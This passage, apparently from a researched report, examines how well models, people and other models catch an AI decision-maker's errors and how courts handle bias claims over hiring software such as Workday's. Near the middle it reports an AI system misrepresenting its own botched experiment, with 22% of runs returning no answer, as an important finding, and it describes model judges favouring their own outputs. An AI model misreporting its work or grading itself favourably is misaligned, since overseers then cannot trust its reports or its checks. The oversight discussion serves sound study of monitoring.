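The bank could easily mistake the correlated checker for the better one, because it disagrees with the model on only 7.2% of cases, compared with 18% for the independent checker. A manager who sees 93% agreement may conclude that the model is doing well, and will be glad to have fewer disagreements to sort out.

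Even a less accurate checker can be more useful if its errors are independent:

| Checker | Wrong decisions missed, per 1,000 cases | Wrong decisions caught | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% error rate, correlation 0.6 | 64 | 36 | 72 |
| 10% error rate, independent | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| 20% error rate, independent | 20 | 80 | 260 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 500 |

The coin toss misses fewer wrong decisions than the correlated checker, but only because it flags half of all cases for review. The bank therefore has to consider how many cases a checker flags as well as how low its correlation is, because somebody must resolve each flag.

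For yes-or-no decisions, the bank can calculate the overlap from the two error rates and how often the decider and checker disagree. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂, and the two disagree on a share d of cases, both are wrong on (e₁ + e₂ − d)/2 of cases. In the first row of the table, that is (0.10 + 0.10 − 0.072)/2 = 0.064. The bank can measure d on its whole caseload, but it still needs cases with known answers to estimate the error rates, and the result is sensitive to those estimates. With the same d, error rates of 8% instead of 10% would give an overlap of 4.4% instead of 6.4%.

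### Measuring how alike two models are

Many tasks have more than two possible answers, and two models can then be wrong in different ways. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity for this situation, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It extends an older measure, error consistency, and has the same general form:

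similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Error consistency compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be. The bank's model and its correlated checker agree in this sense on 92.8% of questions, while independent models would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The similarity score is the excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess, or (0.928 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.6. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

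CAPA makes two changes. It counts different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ but the models hardly disagree. The observed agreement in CAPA is the chance that the models would match if each picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities:

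observed agreement = average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over a question's options. For the expected agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let m be the number of options. Independent models are assumed to spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options, so

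expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

Suppose two models each put 100% probability on one option for every question, and each is right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28.

The even spread is a strong assumption, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Part of a high CAPA score may therefore come from questions that would mislead almost anybody. Jo raised the same problem with other measures of shared error.

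### Model judges favour similar models

AI developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, since human graders are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues tested whether it is enough to make sure that no model grades itself. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions in 14 subjects, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judge models. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

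Judge models gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%.

Some of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine. The remaining correlation probably arises because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own judgment, so it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The experiment can't prove this, because nobody knows how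 to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

Newer models can also err in the same direction. A team led by the University of Cambridge (2026) had three leading AI systems, including versions of Claude and ChatGPT from April 2026, mark more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The systems matched the human examiners' broad grade bands between 35% and 65% of the time. On average, every system gave several points less than the examiner to essays the examiner had marked at 75 out of 100, and several points more to essays marked at 50. If a university used one of these systems to check another, the two systems might well agree on a mark that was too close to the middle.

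Noise in the human marks could explain part of this pattern. An essay that gets 75 from one examiner has probably had some luck, so a second examiner would also tend to give it a lower mark. But noise doesn't explain why the systems' marks depended too much on the essays' language.

### Models that judge their own work

Similarity is greatest when a model checks its own work. If it prefers its own answer to someone else's, it may be biased, or its answer may be better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that models' preference for their own judgments, and for those of related models, persists after researchers account for quality. It also mentions a less suspicious explanation, that a model may consider a certain style good and write in that style. This would still put people who write differently at a disadvantage.

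Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that models choosing between products or academic papers tended to prefer those with descriptions written by a language model. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, looked for the same bias in recruitment. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, had several models write new versions, and asked the models to choose between versions. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Results were less consistent when models compared their own writing with another model's: DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own versions,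 but GPT-4o had no consistent preference.

Better models don't seem to solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater ability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse. A model can also miss its own mistake when it has no other work to compare with its own. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own work to do. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

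These results suggest a risk for a bank that has its model review complaints about the model's own refusals. The model would be comparing its own explanation with the applicant's letter, and might find its explanation more convincing partly because of how it is written. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias in résumé screening by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé or by combining its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing, but more than a third of the bias remained even after the largest reduction.

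King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of academic articles were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite a comparison in which human reviewers of 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Quality matters most if an organisation can afford only one reviewer, but if it already has one AI review, a second review is useful only to the extent that it finds different problems.

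### What a different model can teach

Differences between models also matter when one trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels examples and a larger model learns from the labels. Researchers study this as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves, which is one aim of scalable oversight.

Goel and colleagues paired each of four small models with each of three larger ones and trained each pair on 15 language tasks, for a total of 180 runs. The larger models started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, while the small models, which had already trained on the tasks, averaged 79.2%. After learning from the small models' labels, the larger models averaged 82.5%, higher than the small models.

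The usual explanation is that the small model's labels draw out knowledge the larger model already has. The researchers found evidence that the larger model also learns something new. They trained another copy of each larger model on the correct answers, then looked at test questions that this copy got wrong but the small model got right. The larger models trained on the small models' labels answered 42.2% of those questions correctly. Some of that may be luck, because two versions of a model rarely make exactly the same mistakes. But these larger models also improved more on tasks where they had been less similar to the small models (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy).

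Models that make different mistakes may be getting harder to find. The same paper sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains the trend. Jo's later reanalysis of other leaderboard data is a reason for caution about this finding too. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that two excellent models from rival companies will catch each other's mistakes.

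### People who check models

Many governments want people to check algorithms' decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. EU data protection law, for instance, restricts significant decisions based only on automated processing, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions that use facial recognition. Green concludes that most research suggests people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect. The policies may then do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies blame junior staff for the algorithms' mistakes.

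Psychologists have described two reasons people miss a machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to contrary evidence. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, such as that the machine is usually right.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check a model that is right most of the time. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked before giving a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of the four.

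The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have reached 75% by accepting all its answers. The model got one question wrong for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them (38%) still answered that question correctly. But participants also got about 100 of the 576 questions that the model answered correctly wrong, so they lost more correct answers than they gained by departing from the model's answers.

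Some of the 72 successes weren't real catches. In 20 of them, the model had changed its mind and supported the right answer during the conversation, and in four the participant had apparently clicked the wrong option by accident. In 40 cases, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. The chance of a £6 bonus made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident even in the wrong ones.

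Earlier research had more hopeful results, with people and models together doing better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from one such study and found that the advantage probably came partly from people who already knew things the model didn't. That advantage will shrink as models learn more. The researchers also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but better than either alone when the people were better.

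### A child-welfare office with faulty scores

Staff at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, noticed many of a model's errors. The staff decide which reports to investigate, and from August 2016 the model gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If it estimated a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, the system marked the report for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

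The county later discovered a technical fault that had given the model wrong information, such as zeros in place of parts of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory, but 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest.

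Later events suggest the staff were right to be suspicious. When they investigated the reports with scores that were too low, more than half of the families went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families whose displayed scores were in the same range.

The hotline staff had an advantage over the participants in the question-answering experiment, who could learn about a question only from the model they were checking. The staff heard the call themselves and could look up the family's original records, which the fault hadn't affected. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the model, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors wonder whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The study shows that people can catch a model's errors when they have separate information, but not that they would catch errors in the original records. The fault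 was also a fairly mild test because many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones.

### Do models' errors pass into human judgment?

A person who often consults a model may come to share its errors, which would make them a worse checker even when working alone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. It first had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

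The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how much the models' mistakes have in common. The study defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who correctly give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will both be off by 0.5 in the same direction, though neither made a mistake.

The study then examined 179 questions that had been open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but the true outcomes lay in the same direction. After accounting for that, the study found no significant influence from the models. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and were much more accurate than the models,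 so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

People can share a model's errors without ever having used it. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters overestimated the chance of technological events by 25 percentage points on average, almost exactly as much as the models later did. Human and model biases had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few to prove much, but a correlation makes sense because models learn from what people write. If loan officers have always distrusted irregular income, a model trained on their decisions or on books about lending may distrust it too, and the officers will see nothing wrong when it rejects applicants for that reason.

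### Choosing and testing a checker

The bank should therefore measure a checker's independence instead of guessing it from whether the checker is a person or, if it is a model, who made it. It can start with cases that have known answers, such as loans it granted by lottery. If it has 500 of these and its model was wrong on 50, it can ask each possible checker to decide all 500 without seeing the model's decisions. A checker that misses 32 of the 50 errors has a miss rate of 64%, give or take about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish it from a checker that misses five.

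But fifty errors are too few to measure the overlap within small groups. If only six of them concern self-employed applicants, a checker could miss all six and still look good overall. The bank should add cases from any group it is worried about.

The known answers are usually the most expensive part, because the bank has to make risky loans or pay experts to get them. Running models on the cases costs little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* spent about $20 to $30 on forecasts from three models for its whole study, though long loan files would cost more. At about seven minutes a case, the pace in the question-answering experiment, a person would need 58 hours to check 500 cases. That would cost about £1,000 at the experiment's rate of pay, and more with experienced loan officers. RAND found that its best automatic grader did at least as well as a small group of non-experts, for several orders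 of magnitude less time and money. Banks will therefore be tempted to use models as checkers, including models that share the deciding model's mistakes.

It is easier to measure how much a decision-maker's errors overlap with its checker's when one model makes all the decisions. Forty loan officers who check each other form 780 possible pairs, and nobody could collect enough cases to measure them all. With one model and one checker, a single measurement covers every decision. That measurement is valid only until either of them is updated, so the bank needs to keep the test cases private and repeat it after each update.

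Next, the bank should choose the checker that misses the fewest errors without raising more flags than its staff can resolve. At seven minutes per flag, the independent checker in the table creates 21 hours of staff work per 1,000 cases, compared with about eight for the correlated one. Whoever resolves the flags also needs information beyond the two conflicting answers, such as original bank statements or a phone call to the applicant.

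A checker that did well in a trial may miss a larger share of errors when they are rare and the queue is long. The bank can test this by planting errors in the queue, using old cases with known answers and attaching the wrong decision to each. If the checker flags 40 of 100 planted errors, its catch rate is about 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. The bank can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors the checker missed. If the checker finds 36 real errors in 1,000 decisions, there were probably about 36/0.4 = 90, of which it missed 54.

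That estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If the bank reverses decisions at random, it will plant refusals of obviously excellent applicants, which any checker would notice. The model's real mistakes look more reasonable, especially to a similar model. The bank would do better to plant mistakes that the model actually made and that an appeal or a later repayment revealed. If the checker is a language model, the bank also has to make sure that the checker can't recognise the planted cases as a test.

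Checking 100 planted cases takes a person about 12 hours, plus the time to prepare them. The bank must also make sure no planted decision reaches a customer. In child protection, planting errors among live reports is too risky. De-Arteaga and her co-authors say that an experiment with wrong scores in real cases would be unethical, and they could study the question only because the fault happened by accident. An office like Allegheny County's could use closed cases in training sessions instead, although staff may be more careful when they know they are in training.

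Finally, people should decide before they see the model's answer. This isn't enough if they can change their answers afterwards. In the question-answering experiment, participants also answered alone first, then moved toward the model's answer. The bank should keep the first answer and send any disagreement to a third person, without saying which answer came from the model.

This human check takes the most work, because each case needs a full decision instead of a quick look at the model's reasons. A bank that makes 10,000 decisions a month could do it for a random 5%, which would take the same 58 hours as the initial test. The bank also has to keep enough loan officers practiced at deciding without the model, which is easy to overlook when the model was meant to replace them.

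Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its form of human oversight works and publish that evidence for public review and approval. An agency could meet part of this requirement by reporting how many planted errors its staff caught in a trial, how many correct decisions they wrongly flagged, and how long they had for each case.

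## Proving the failure in court

A bank that finds mistakes in its own model can correct them without proving anything to anyone else, but an applicant who wants to force a correction usually has to sue and give the court particular kinds of proof about a particular defendant. In the United States, the legal claim that best fits a faulty model is disparate impact, because the plaintiff doesn't have to show that anybody meant to discriminate.

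### What a plaintiff must show

In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), a ruling in the job applicants' lawsuit against Workday, Judge Rita Lin writes that the plaintiff must show a significant disparity that harms a protected group, identify the specific practice or selection criterion at issue, and show that it caused the disparity. In *Griggs*, the practice was Duke Power's diploma requirement, which caused a disparity in promotions because far fewer Black employees had diplomas.

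The employer can still defend the practice. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional procedure under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The employer has to show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff can then win only by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Employers have an easier defence against age claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, because they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

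A statistical test can establish a disparity regardless of who makes the decisions. Having many separate deciders mainly makes it harder to prove the other two elements, that there is a specific practice and that it caused the disparity. If forty loan officers weigh applications in their own ways, there may be no single practice to name, and a gap in the bank's totals may come from only a few of the officers.

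### Many juries and many managers

*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) shows that a pattern across many decision-makers may prove little about any one of them. A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. His challenge was constitutional, so he had to prove intent, which a disparate-impact plaintiff doesn't. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases led by David Baldus, a law professor. Black defendants received a death sentence in 22% of cases with white victims and 1% of cases with Black victims. After the researchers controlled for 39 other factors, the odds of a death sentence for defendants of any race were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

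The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid and still ruled against McCleskey, by five votes to four. The majority said he had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Each death sentence came from a different jury that had considered the facts of one crime, and different prosecutors had chosen which cases to pursue. McCleskey's lawyers couldn't ask the jurors either, because courts generally don't let anyone question jurors about the reasons for a verdict.

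Justice Brennan's dissent reported that in cases about as serious as McCleskey's, the death-sentence rate was 34% when the victim was white and 14% when the victim was Black. On those figures, 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death for killing a white person, or 59%, would have been spared if the victim had been Black. Race had therefore more likely than not determined the sentence of a defendant like McCleskey, but nobody could tell whether McCleskey himself was among them. If a single model had recommended all these sentences, his lawyers could have asked to re-run his case through it with only the victim's race changed.

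*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) concerned a different obstacle, whether people can bring their claims together. Three women sought to represent about 1.5 million current and former female employees, alleging that Wal-Mart paid women less than men and promoted them less often. Women held about 70% of hourly jobs but only 33% of management jobs. Local managers at some 3,400 stores had wide discretion and made most of the decisions about pay and promotion.

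A class action needs a common question whose answer would help resolve every member's claim at once. Five of the nine justices found no such question. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that leaving decisions to local managers is "a policy against having uniform employment practices". The women's statistics showed gaps by region, but he pointed out that a few stores could produce a regional gap. Similarly, ten biased caseworkers could produce a gap in a benefits office of a hundred. The plaintiffs also submitted about 120 women's accounts of discrimination, or one for every 12,500 class members.

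The Court ruled that the women couldn't try to prove discrimination together, without deciding whether Wal-Mart had discriminated. Having to prove it separately prevents many people from proving it at all, because one employee's lost wages rarely cover the cost of the experts and records such a case needs.

An earlier decision, *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), had partly helped employees in this position. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee in Texas, applied for four promotions, and each time her supervisors chose a white candidate without following formal criteria. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can challenge subjective judgment as a practice with a disparate impact, because otherwise an employer could escape *Griggs* by combining its test with an interview and letting managers decide. But Watson still had to show a disparity and its cause, and the majority in *Dukes*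 said that allowing such claims doesn't mean everyone under a discretionary system has the same one. *Watson* is therefore most useful against a single office where a few supervisors make the decisions.

*Dukes* also contains an exception that may matter more than the rule in cases about models. The majority repeated an earlier suggestion that if an employer used a biased test, everyone the test might have harmed could sue together, and a model that scores every applicant is much more like a test than like the managers of 3,400 stores.

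### A vendor's system as one policy

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him. The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that software rather than a person screened the applications. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications, not protected characteristics.

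A hundred rejections sound like strong evidence, but it is hard to say how strong. According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, or 7.6%. If Mobley had that chance each time and the decisions were independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be

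(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. If his chance were half the average, perhaps because he applied for very competitive jobs, it would be about 2%. Many people apply for a hundred jobs, so some will have a record like his through bad luck. The decisions may not have been independent either. If one tool gave him similar scores everywhere, the hundred rejections would be closer to one judgment repeated a hundred times, and they wouldn't show whether that judgment was fair. To find out, the plaintiffs need records of how the tool treated other people.

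Workday also isn't the employer that rejected him. In July 2024 Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains how the judge distinguished Workday from an ordinary software supplier. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everybody over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't responsible, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly take part by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

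In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. A collective action under the age law includes only people who choose to join, whereas a class action can cover people who never respond. Members must be "similarly situated", and Judge Lin found that they were because the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday applied one "unified policy" to them all by having its AI assess their applications. Common evidence could therefore address the disparity, the practice and the causal link.

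Workday objected that the policy wasn't uniform, since employers choose whether to turn the AI features on. Judge Lin answered that the collective already excluded applicants to employers that hadn't turned them on. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied since September 2020 and whom the AI assessed but didn't recommend, if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. Workday also argued that the effects of one feature would vary with each employer's existing workforce. The judge replied that in almost every large disparate-impact case, some regions or divisions show a smaller gap than others, or none, and that plaintiffs can still prove the net effect of a shared policy. That is a reasonable basis for letting people sue together, but opposite gaps at two employers can cancel out in a pooled figure.

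To support her ruling that Workday's applicants could sue together, Judge Lin cited the passage on biased tests in *Dukes*, the decision that had prevented Wal-Mart's employees from doing so. She also quoted an appeals court's statement that claims based on a shared policy "rise and fall together".

All this came at a preliminary stage. The judge asked whether the plaintiffs had made substantial allegations of a common policy, and declined to weigh the evidence while the parties were still collecting it. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes this standard as a "low bar". The only direct consequence was that applicants would receive notice of the lawsuit and could join. No court has found that Workday's tools are biased, and Workday can still present evidence that its system doesn't work in a unified way.

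Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and warned that a notice could invite claims from hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin did not accept this as a reason to withhold notice, since a company accused of widespread discrimination would naturally have many possible victims. More than 15,000 people have joined the case.

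### Who has the evidence

The common question helps the plaintiffs only if they can get the evidence to answer it. They asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' applicant records, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on May 29, 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

The judge held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered the bias tests. Workday had said that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was to obtain legal advice, and that it hadn't given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs pointed out that a Workday fact sheet mentioned its bias testing. She replied that telling the public that tests exist isn't enough to give up the privilege.

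The plaintiffs had a different problem getting the applicant records. Workday's contracts let it produce customers' data if a court orders it to, but Judge Beeler ruled that this didn't give Workday control of the data, because it had no right to obtain the data on demand. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed other companies for the data, and some told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to work together to resolve the matter.

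A year earlier, Judge Lin had thought the same contract exception would probably let Workday access the data to notify applicants. According to Strydom, after the May 2026 decision she sent back only the question of whether Workday possessed the records simply because they were on its servers. In July the court again ruled that it did not, because customers' records are in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely. The ruling on the bias tests also remained in place.

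One vendor's software may have assessed all these applicants, but each employer owns its own part of the results. If the employers won't cooperate, the plaintiffs have to get the records from each one separately, which suing a single vendor seemed to avoid. A plaintiff suing a single employer that built its own model wouldn't have this problem, because the same company would own both the model and the applicants' records.

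Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarizes a test that Workday commissioned from an outside firm, Secretariat. Spotlight grades applicants from A to D by how well their qualifications match the job. Secretariat examined the grades of applicants to Workday itself, in the New York City area, between September 2025 and February 2026. It included only the five job profiles with the most applications, and excluded people who hadn't stated their race or gender. The summary reports "no evidence of disparate impact".

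The published test is of little use to the court in the main dispute. The collective action concerns age, which the summary doesn't mention, and the privileged tests concerned an older feature, Candidate Skills Match. Workday also cautions that results may differ with other jobs, applicants and settings. Its lawyers may have had good reason to protect the privileged tests whatever the results, so keeping them secret doesn't imply that the results were bad. But a company that can choose which tests to publish will tend to publish favourable ones, as researchers suspected New York's employers did.

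Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias testing to keep it privileged. One argument for allowing this is that a company might not look for problems at all if plaintiffs could use whatever it found. But the organisation best able to test the model may then know whether it is biased while the people suing it spend years trying to find out.

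The plaintiffs did win one request. Because Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, Judge Beeler ordered it to produce its EEO-1 reports and the documents it had prepared for the federal office that oversees government contractors' hiring. These records may show whether the company knew of possible disparities among its own staff. Future plaintiffs may not have EEO-1 reports to request if the EEOC stops requiring them, as it proposed in July 2026.

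### The rulings of March and June 2026

On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age law protects existing employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Accepting it could have ended the age claim. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have taken Workday's view, but neither binds a court in California. Judge Lin dismissed some claims, including one plaintiff's physical disability discrimination claim, because the complaint didn't explain how the software had disadvantaged that plaintiff or others like her. The plaintiffs filed a new version of the complaint three weeks later.

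The new version mostly survived. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Judge Lin ruled on June 22 that the plaintiffs could pursue their claim that Workday's tools screen out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the procedure for adding it.

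She also held that California's discrimination law can cover out-of-state residents who apply for out-of-state jobs, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that the law didn't apply to them. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this position "odd" at a hearing, since it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries.

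Together the two rulings give applicants an advantage they wouldn't have if each employer used its own recruiters. If a company in Chicago rejects an older applicant, the applicant has no disparate-impact age claim against it in the local federal courts, which follow the Seventh Circuit, but may have one against Workday in San Francisco. But the advantage depends on higher courts agreeing with Judge Lin, and a reversal could end thousands of people's age claims at once.

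### What Workday says is missing

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a full class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and, in a separate filing, asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny summarises both filings, which give only Workday's side. No court has yet ruled on the arguments in them.

Workday's most damaging argument is that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data from discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, don't include it. In 2025 Judge Lin had expected graduation years or employment histories to serve as a substitute. Workday also says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If both statements are accurate, the age claim currently lacks evidence of disparity and causation, two of its three elements, although the plaintiffs would reply that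 Workday and its customers have the records they need.

Workday also disputes that there is a single practice. The applicants are challenging three features: Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. The features don't all come from the same developer, so a finding about one may not apply to the others. Workday adds that for most of the 15,000 people who joined, there is no evidence that any of the features assessed them.

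Workday also relies on the plaintiffs' declarations about their job searches, but these can't show whether the features changed anybody's chances. The plaintiffs mention 112 employers that had turned on at least one of the features and nearly 500 that hadn't, and Workday says applicants describe the same outcomes at both groups, rejection or silence. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly have rejections to describe, wherever they applied.

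Comparing the two groups of employers could still be a useful test. Suppose the employers without the features invite 20% of younger applicants and 17% of older ones to interview, while the employers with them invite 20% and 12%. The age gap is 3 percentage points without the features and 8 with them, so the features might account for 5 points. But the employers may also differ in other ways, such as the jobs they offer, so comparing the gap at each employer before and after it turned a feature on would be more convincing. Both comparisons require applicants' ages and outcomes from many employers, records that the plaintiffs have had trouble getting.

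Judge Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027. By then the lawsuit will be four years old, and the parties will still be arguing about whether applicants can sue together.

### Federal enforcement

The government has stopped supporting this kind of claim. The EEOC backed Mobley when Workday first moved to dismiss the case, and cited its own guidance on how algorithms can cause adverse impact. It later deleted that guidance. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Law reported.

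Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. So individuals can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, as they can under the age and disability laws. States can also enforce their own laws. Since October 2025, for example, California's regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which should help future plaintiffs reconstruct what happened.

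But private plaintiffs can't fully replace the EEOC. The agency can demand records during an investigation, before anyone files a lawsuit, and it could ask a vendor and its customers for their records at the same time. It can also sue on behalf of a large group without meeting the requirements for a class action, as the Supreme Court held in *General Telephone v. EEOC* (1980). It could therefore avoid the obstacle that defeated the women in *Dukes*. Applicants also may not know that they have a claim. According to experts cited by Claims Journal, there are few lawsuits over hiring software partly because applicants don't know when employers use it.

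The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. According to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*, the department alleged that the guidelines effectively pressured employers to consider race in hiring and promotion. According to Knappenberger, the opinion would limit liability to practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Courts would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job. A plaintiff would also have to rule out other causes of the disparity and propose an alternative that served the employer equally well.

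That version of the law would protect most faulty models. A tool that compares a résumé with a job advertisement has an obvious connection to the job, even if it gives older people lower scores for no good reason. Disparate impact suited these cases because nobody may have intended that result, and the claim doesn't require proof of intent.

Courts don't have to follow the opinion, though a judge may find it persuasive. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misreads Title VII and misdescribes how plaintiffs prove disparate impact (essay abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). The opinion concerns Title VII, so it doesn't directly affect Mobley's claims under the age law or California law. If the Supreme Court adopted the opinion's reasoning, the race and sex claims against Workday would become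 much harder to prove.

### One trial for everyone

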